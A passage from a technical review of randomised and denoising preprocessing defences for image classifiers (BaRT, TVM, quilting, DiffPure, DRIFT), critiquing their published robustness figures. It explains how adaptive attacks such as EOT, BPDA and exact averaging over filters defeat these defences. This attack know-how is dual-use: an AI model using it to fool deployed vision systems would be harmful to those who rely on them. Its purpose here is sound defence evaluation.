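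*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) calls BaRT one of the few defences that still resist tailored attacks, citing 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That figure is probably the 29.9% that Sitawarin and colleagues measured for their own tuned defence. At the same perturbation limit of 8/255, adversarial training without random transformations kept 45% accuracy, so 29% is weak support for randomness.

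*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) applies EOT to a random choice among five transformations: local smoothing, non-local means (another denoiser), TVM, JPEG compression, and cropping with rescaling. The resulting images stayed adversarial under all of them except cropping with rescaling. A single perturbation could therefore defeat TVM and three other transformations, which weakens the case for combining transformations as a defence. The set did not include quilting.

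### Training the network to tolerate the randomness

A random transformation usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so defenders normally train the network on transformed images to compensate. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that this training weakens the defence, because the network becomes less robust as it becomes more invariant, meaning more likely to give the same answer whatever the transformation does.

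As a simplified case, suppose the network gives a transformed picture the same label as the untransformed one in a share $a$ of random draws of the transformation, for both clean and attacked pictures. If the network labels a clean picture correctly, the defended system does so in at least a share $a$ of draws. If an attacker who ignores the transformation finds a perturbation that makes the undefended network wrong, the defended system gives the same wrong label in a share $a$ of draws, so it can be right in at most $1 - a$ of them.

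| Agreement $a$ | Clean pictures right, at least | Attacked pictures right, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 99% | 1% |

In practice, agreement is often lower on attacked pictures than on clean ones, particularly when the attacked picture is just across a decision boundary. This is why random transformations succeed against weak attacks. But an attacker can push the picture further past the boundary, and training on transformed pictures tends to raise agreement on both attacked and clean pictures.

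The quilting results of Guo, Rana and colleagues fit this. With quilting in front of it, the unchanged ResNet-50 misclassified many clean images and got 30-40% of the attacked ones right. Retraining on quilted images raised clean accuracy to about 70%, but accuracy under attacks computed on the retrained network was again roughly 30-40%. The tests of the two networks differ in other ways, including the number of candidate patches, so the comparison is only suggestive.

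*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, by the same group, adds in its abstract that most random defences lack enough randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD. If so, an attacker often doesn't need EOT, and a defence that fails under plain PGD needs no elaborate evaluation. In slides on the paper, Gao concedes that random preprocessing still makes black-box attacks harder. Gao recommends looking for randomness that forces the attacker to solve separate problems whose solutions do not transfer, for instance by using different kinds of input.

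### Moving the pixels to defeat the stand-in

Qiu and colleagues took another route in 2020 and designed a transformation for which the identity is a poor stand-in. It begins with feature distillation, the redesigned JPEG compression of Liu and colleagues, and continues with a random distortion of the picture:

1. Choose one of the four corners at random as the starting point.
2. Divide the picture into a grid and stretch or compress each cell by a random amount, up to 15%.
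3. Copy the distorted cells into a regular grid, which drops some pixels and displaces most of the others.
4. Crop or pad the result to the original size.

The displacements add up from cell to cell, so BPDA with the identity tends to send each part of the gradient back to the wrong place. Qiu and colleagues measured how far each transformation moves a picture from the original, and found 0.19 for the combined method and 0.034 for TVM.

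The test used 100 ImageNet pictures that an Inception V3 network labelled correctly, with targeted attacks and 30 draws per step. After 50 rounds of BPDA with EOT, accuracy was still above 50% and the attack reached its target less than 10% of the time. When the attack continued until the root-mean-square perturbation reached 0.05, about 13 brightness levels, accuracy was 58% and targeted success was 7%.

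Those last two figures imply that 35% of the pictures received a label that was neither correct nor the attacker's target. An untargeted attacker would count these as successes too, which brings the success rate to 42%, even though the attack was aimed at specific labels. Qiu and colleagues expected the defence to handle untargeted attacks equally well, but did not run any.

The same experiment included TVM for comparison. BPDA alone, without averaging over the dropout, reduced TVM's accuracy to below 5% within 50 rounds and produced the target label more than 90% of the time. Approximating TVM with the identity function is therefore enough to defeat it, at least at this generous limit.

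Qiu and colleagues also broke their own defence. Their "semi-brute-force" attack leaves out the compression step and runs EOT through the distortion alone, then tests each result against the whole system until one works. Accuracy was 40% after 50 rounds and 8% after 10,000, when the attack reached its target on 90% of the pictures. Repeating the compression step raised the number of rounds needed for 50% success from 59 to 538 with two compressions, and to more than 10,000 with three.

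They call the attack impractical because the 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours. If that time covers all 100 pictures, the attack takes about 12 minutes per picture on a machine with four older graphics cards, which is not prohibitive.

Qiu and colleagues do not appear to have tried a more direct attack. Once the random distortion has been drawn, every output pixel comes from a known place in the input, so an attacker can pass the gradient back through the distortion and use the identity to approximate only the compression. The attack in the last row of the BaRT table combined exact and approximate gradients in a similar way. Using exact gradients for most transformations halved the accuracy that remained when the attack used imitation networks. Three rounds of compression might still resist the direct attack, because coarse rounding makes the identity less useful.

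### An adversarially trained network behind the transformation

Adversarial training does not depend on the attacker failing to find a gradient, and a transformation might add some protection on top.

For TVM without dropout, combining the two is at least safe in one respect. Its output never moves further than its input, measured in Euclidean length. Suppose the network gives the correct label to every picture within an L2 distance $\epsilon$ of the smoothed picture $g(x)$. If the attacker replaces $x$ by some $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of it, then

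$$\|g(x') - g(x)\|_2 \leq \|x' - x\|_2 \leq \epsilon,$$

and the network still labels $g(x')$ correctly. The smoothing therefore preserves whatever L2 robustness the network has around smoothed pictures. It adds to that robustness only if it shrinks the attacker's perturbation, and an informed attacker can choose smooth shifts and changes on slopes, which TVM barely shrinks.

Random dropout removes the guarantee that total variation minimisation won't lengthen a change to the picture. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, when the draw keeps only the first, both output pixels depend on that one input, so a change of length 1 becomes one of length $\sqrt{2}$. In the earlier quilting example, a switch of patches made a change about 16 times longer, which could move a picture far outside the region where adversarial training had made the network reliable.

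Qiu and colleagues' table comparing many defences gives no information about combining TVM or quilting with adversarial training, although it marks both as combined with it and lists 0% for each. Those results come from the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, which were apparently run on a network without adversarial training.

Sitawarin and colleagues trained their tuned random-transformation defence on adversarial examples from their own strong attack and compared it with two forms of ordinary adversarial training: the PGD version of Mądry and colleagues, and a variant called TRADES.

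| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, limit 16/255 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 78% | 37% | 82% | 45% |
| TRADES | 87% | 33% | 81% | 47% |
| Random transformations | 89% | 6% | 81% | 30% |
| Random transformations and adversarial training | 89% | 9% | 81% | 41% |

On Imagenette, TRADES had almost the same clean accuracy as the combination and nearly four times its robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped the random defence a lot, but the network would have done better without the transformations.

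Sitawarin and colleagues blame the attack used in training. Ten steps of PGD come close to the strongest known attack on an ordinary network, but their attack on the random defence needs more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levels off. They could run only 50 steps per training example, so the network learned to resist weak examples. The noise that makes a random defence hard to attack also makes it hard to train, and an attacker altering one picture can run far more steps per picture than a defender preparing a whole training set.

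Transformations may be more useful for making training examples. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports that training on perturbations optimised to survive random transformations raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and by 1.1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. Merely transforming ordinary attacks had no effect. The gains are small, but they come from a better-trained network and do not require hiding gradients.

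A smoothing step can also become part of the network. In 2025, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani proposed a first layer that processes 15 by 15 pixels at a time and then keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, combined this layer with adversarial training and tested it on ImageNet with a ResNet-v2, limiting perturbations to 4/255. Accuracy was 25.1% under PGD and 24.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 16.3% and 3.1% for adversarial training alone. This is fairly weak evidence for combining denoising with adversarial training, because the adversarially trained baseline did badly and the version with the new layer had trained only on one-step attacks.

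### Denoisers trained on attacked pictures

TVM cannot tell fine texture from an adversarial pattern of the same size, but a trained denoiser can in principle learn the difference.

Pramanick and colleagues built such a denoiser around a transformer, a network design that relates distant parts of its input. The denoiser combines the picture with its fine detail from a wavelet transform at three scales, and learns to reproduce the clean picture. They then froze the denoiser and retrained the classifier on its output for attacked pictures. They tested only on small pictures, from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10.

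A denoiser of this kind is itself a neural network, so an attacker can backpropagate through it without any stand-in and treat the denoiser and classifier as one longer network. The denoiser can even move attacked pictures further from the clean ones. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the average L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences, between the two. Under a white-box attack, it was 7.51 before preprocessing and 18.68 afterwards, about two and a half times as large.

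The paper's remedy is to train the preprocessor on attacks computed through the complete system. This applies adversarial training to the denoiser, so its effectiveness depends on the strength of the attack used in training.

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, use optimisation to correct each picture as it arrives. They observe that when networks misclassify attacked pictures, the predictions usually have low entropy, meaning that nearly all the probability falls on one label. Their method first alters the picture to raise the entropy, then alters it again to lower the entropy, in the hope that the network settles on the right label. They present the method as an addition to existing purifiers and report large improvements.

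But the attacker can set the confidence, and one who knew about the correction could vary the margin $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack until a value got past it. Ma and colleagues' plots show that weaker attacks can leave higher entropy, which is why they adjust the correction to the apparent strength of the attack.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Weili Nie and colleagues used one as a defence in 2022, under the name DiffPure. The method does not start from pure noise. It adds a moderate amount to the attacked picture $x'$,

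$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x' + \sqrt{1 - \alpha}\;n,$$

where $n$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time $t$ increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result.

TVM produces an image with few differences between neighbouring pixels, so it can flatten textures such as fur or gravel. The diffusion model can restore them because it generates a plausible photograph. The restored texture is partly invented, like the fragments in a quilted image, but the model fits it to everything around it rather than just to 25 pixels.

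The added noise mainly hides the perturbation's fine detail. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker can change each value by 4/255, or 0.016. At a single pixel, the noise is 16 times larger than the perturbation. But averaging over a square $k$ pixels wide shrinks the noise to $0.25/k$ and leaves an even shift in brightness at 0.016.

| Width of the shifted square | Noise in its average | Shift, in multiples of that noise |
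|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 16 pixels | 0.016 | 1 |
| 64 pixels | 0.004 | 4 |

At 64 pixels the shift is easy to distinguish from the noise, and a photograph with a slightly brighter area is still plausible, so the model is unlikely to remove it. Smooth changes can get past a diffusion purifier for much the same reason that they get past TVM. How often they then fool the classifier would need to be tested experimentally.

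Computing a gradient through the purifier takes a lot of time and memory, because backpropagation has to pass through every denoising step. Guesmi and Shafique report that just running the purifier takes up to 17 seconds and 7 gigabytes per picture, and they did not have enough memory to compute the full gradient. Testers have therefore relied on approximations, and the published robustness depends on how accurate these are.

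| Attack at 4/255 | DiffPure, ResNet-v2 | DiffPure, DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 73.6% |
| PGD, ignoring the defence | 65.4% | 61.6% |
| PGD with EOT | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| AutoAttack, ignoring the defence | 67.0% | 63.2% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 40.9% | 43.2% |

DeiT-S is a small vision transformer. On ResNet-v2, an attacker who ignores the purifier barely lowers accuracy, while one who takes it into account removes over a third of the accuracy. That still leaves far more than the 0% for TVM and quilting. But PGD is more effective than AutoAttack here, as it was against the random transformations of Sitawarin and colleagues. They explain that AutoAttack usually stops at the first wrong label, and a random defence may well return the right one on the next draw.

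The 36-43% is thus an upper bound, and a loose one if the gradients were poor. In a review of earlier work, Ma and colleagues write that diffusion-based purification was significantly less robust when researchers tested it with alternative gradients. TVM had also looked strong until researchers computed an adequate gradient.

### Filters with conflicting gradients

Guesmi and Shafique's own defence, DRIFT, makes no attempt to remove the perturbation. It trains four small filters, each of which adds a slight correction to the picture through two convolutional layers, and puts one of them at random in front of an unchanged classifier. Training keeps clean accuracy high and pushes the gradients through different filters apart. For the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ of two filters, the quantity to reduce is the squared cosine of the angle between them,

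$$\Gamma = \left(\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|_2\,\|g_j\|_2}\right)^2,$$

which Guesmi and Shafique call gradient consensus. They argue that EOT succeeds against JPEG compression and BaRT because the gradients of different draws mostly agree.

Their adaptive tests on ImageNet use a perturbation limit of 4/255, 40 steps and five draws per step. The table gives the range across the networks they tested.

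| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, BPDA with EOT | 0% | 0% |
| BaRT, BPDA with EOT | 5-11% | 0-9% |
| DRIFT, BPDA with EOT | 54-64% | 51-61% |
| DRIFT, EOT alone | 48-57% | 48-55% |

The JPEG and BaRT rows agree with earlier findings. BaRT scores lower here than its 25% on Imagenette despite a smaller limit, which is unsurprising with 1,000 classes instead of ten.

EOT alone is a stronger attack on DRIFT than BPDA with EOT, reducing accuracy on ResNet-v2 to 53.8% rather than 60.2%. DRIFT's filters are differentiable, so BPDA only replaces a correct gradient with an approximation. Guesmi and Shafique nevertheless emphasise the results for BPDA with EOT in their text.

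Five draws are also too few. On ViT-B/16, another vision transformer, they measured what happens with more:

| Limit | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At 4/255, going from five draws to 20 lowers accuracy by 19 points, and accuracy is still falling. The attacker could compute the exact average instead of sampling, using one gradient for each of the four filters, plus a fifth if some pictures go through unfiltered. Five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time, and even in 20 draws the share of any one filter typically differs from 25% by about 10 percentage points. An attack using the exact average would need less computation than the one in the first column and should be stronger than the one in the last.

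The theory behind DRIFT has a related gap. Its main theorem bounds how well a perturbation computed on one filter transfers to the others, whereas a white-box attacker can use all of them together. Suppose the four gradients have length 1 and are at right angles, so that $\Gamma = 0$ for every pair. Their sum has length 2, and an L2 step of length $\epsilon$ along it raises the loss of each filter by

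$$\epsilon\, g_i \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4}{2} = \frac{\epsilon}{2}.$$

Making the gradients orthogonal thus halves the first-order effect of the attack, and the attacker can compensate by doubling the perturbation. Opposed gradients would protect better, since a step that strengthened the attack against one filter would weaken it against another. But the training penalises the squared cosine between gradients, which is 1 for opposite directions, so it penalises opposed gradients as heavily as identical ones.

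Guesmi and Shafique also check that DRIFT does not obfuscate gradients. They compare the slope of the loss predicted by the gradient with the measured slope along random directions, and take the small difference as reassurance. The median gradient has a length of 1.67. For a picture with 150,528 values, its slope along a random direction is typically about

$$\frac{1.67}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0043.$$

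The reported median differences are between 0.0048 and 0.0077, so the error is at least as large as the slope being checked. Comparing the two along the gradient would be a much better check. The picture of a smooth, almost flat loss surface has the same weakness, because it also uses random directions.

The number of pictures tested is not stated. Many of the percentages fit a test of 189 pictures (84.66%, for example, is 160 of 189), in which case a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The DiffPure figures do not fit that number and may come from a different test. With 20 draws, DRIFT's 39% on ViT-B/16 is close to the 36-43% in the DiffPure table, although the networks differ. DRIFT is certainly faster, at 0.4 milliseconds per picture.

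The adversarially trained networks in the comparison kept between 2% and 25% accuracy at the same limit of 4/255, well below DRIFT. Two of the three kinds were trained on single-step attacks, which often produces networks that fail against iterated attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept 37% accuracy at four times that limit, though on the easier Imagenette dataset. A fair comparison would attack DRIFT using the exact average over its filters and test it against a network trained with many attack steps.
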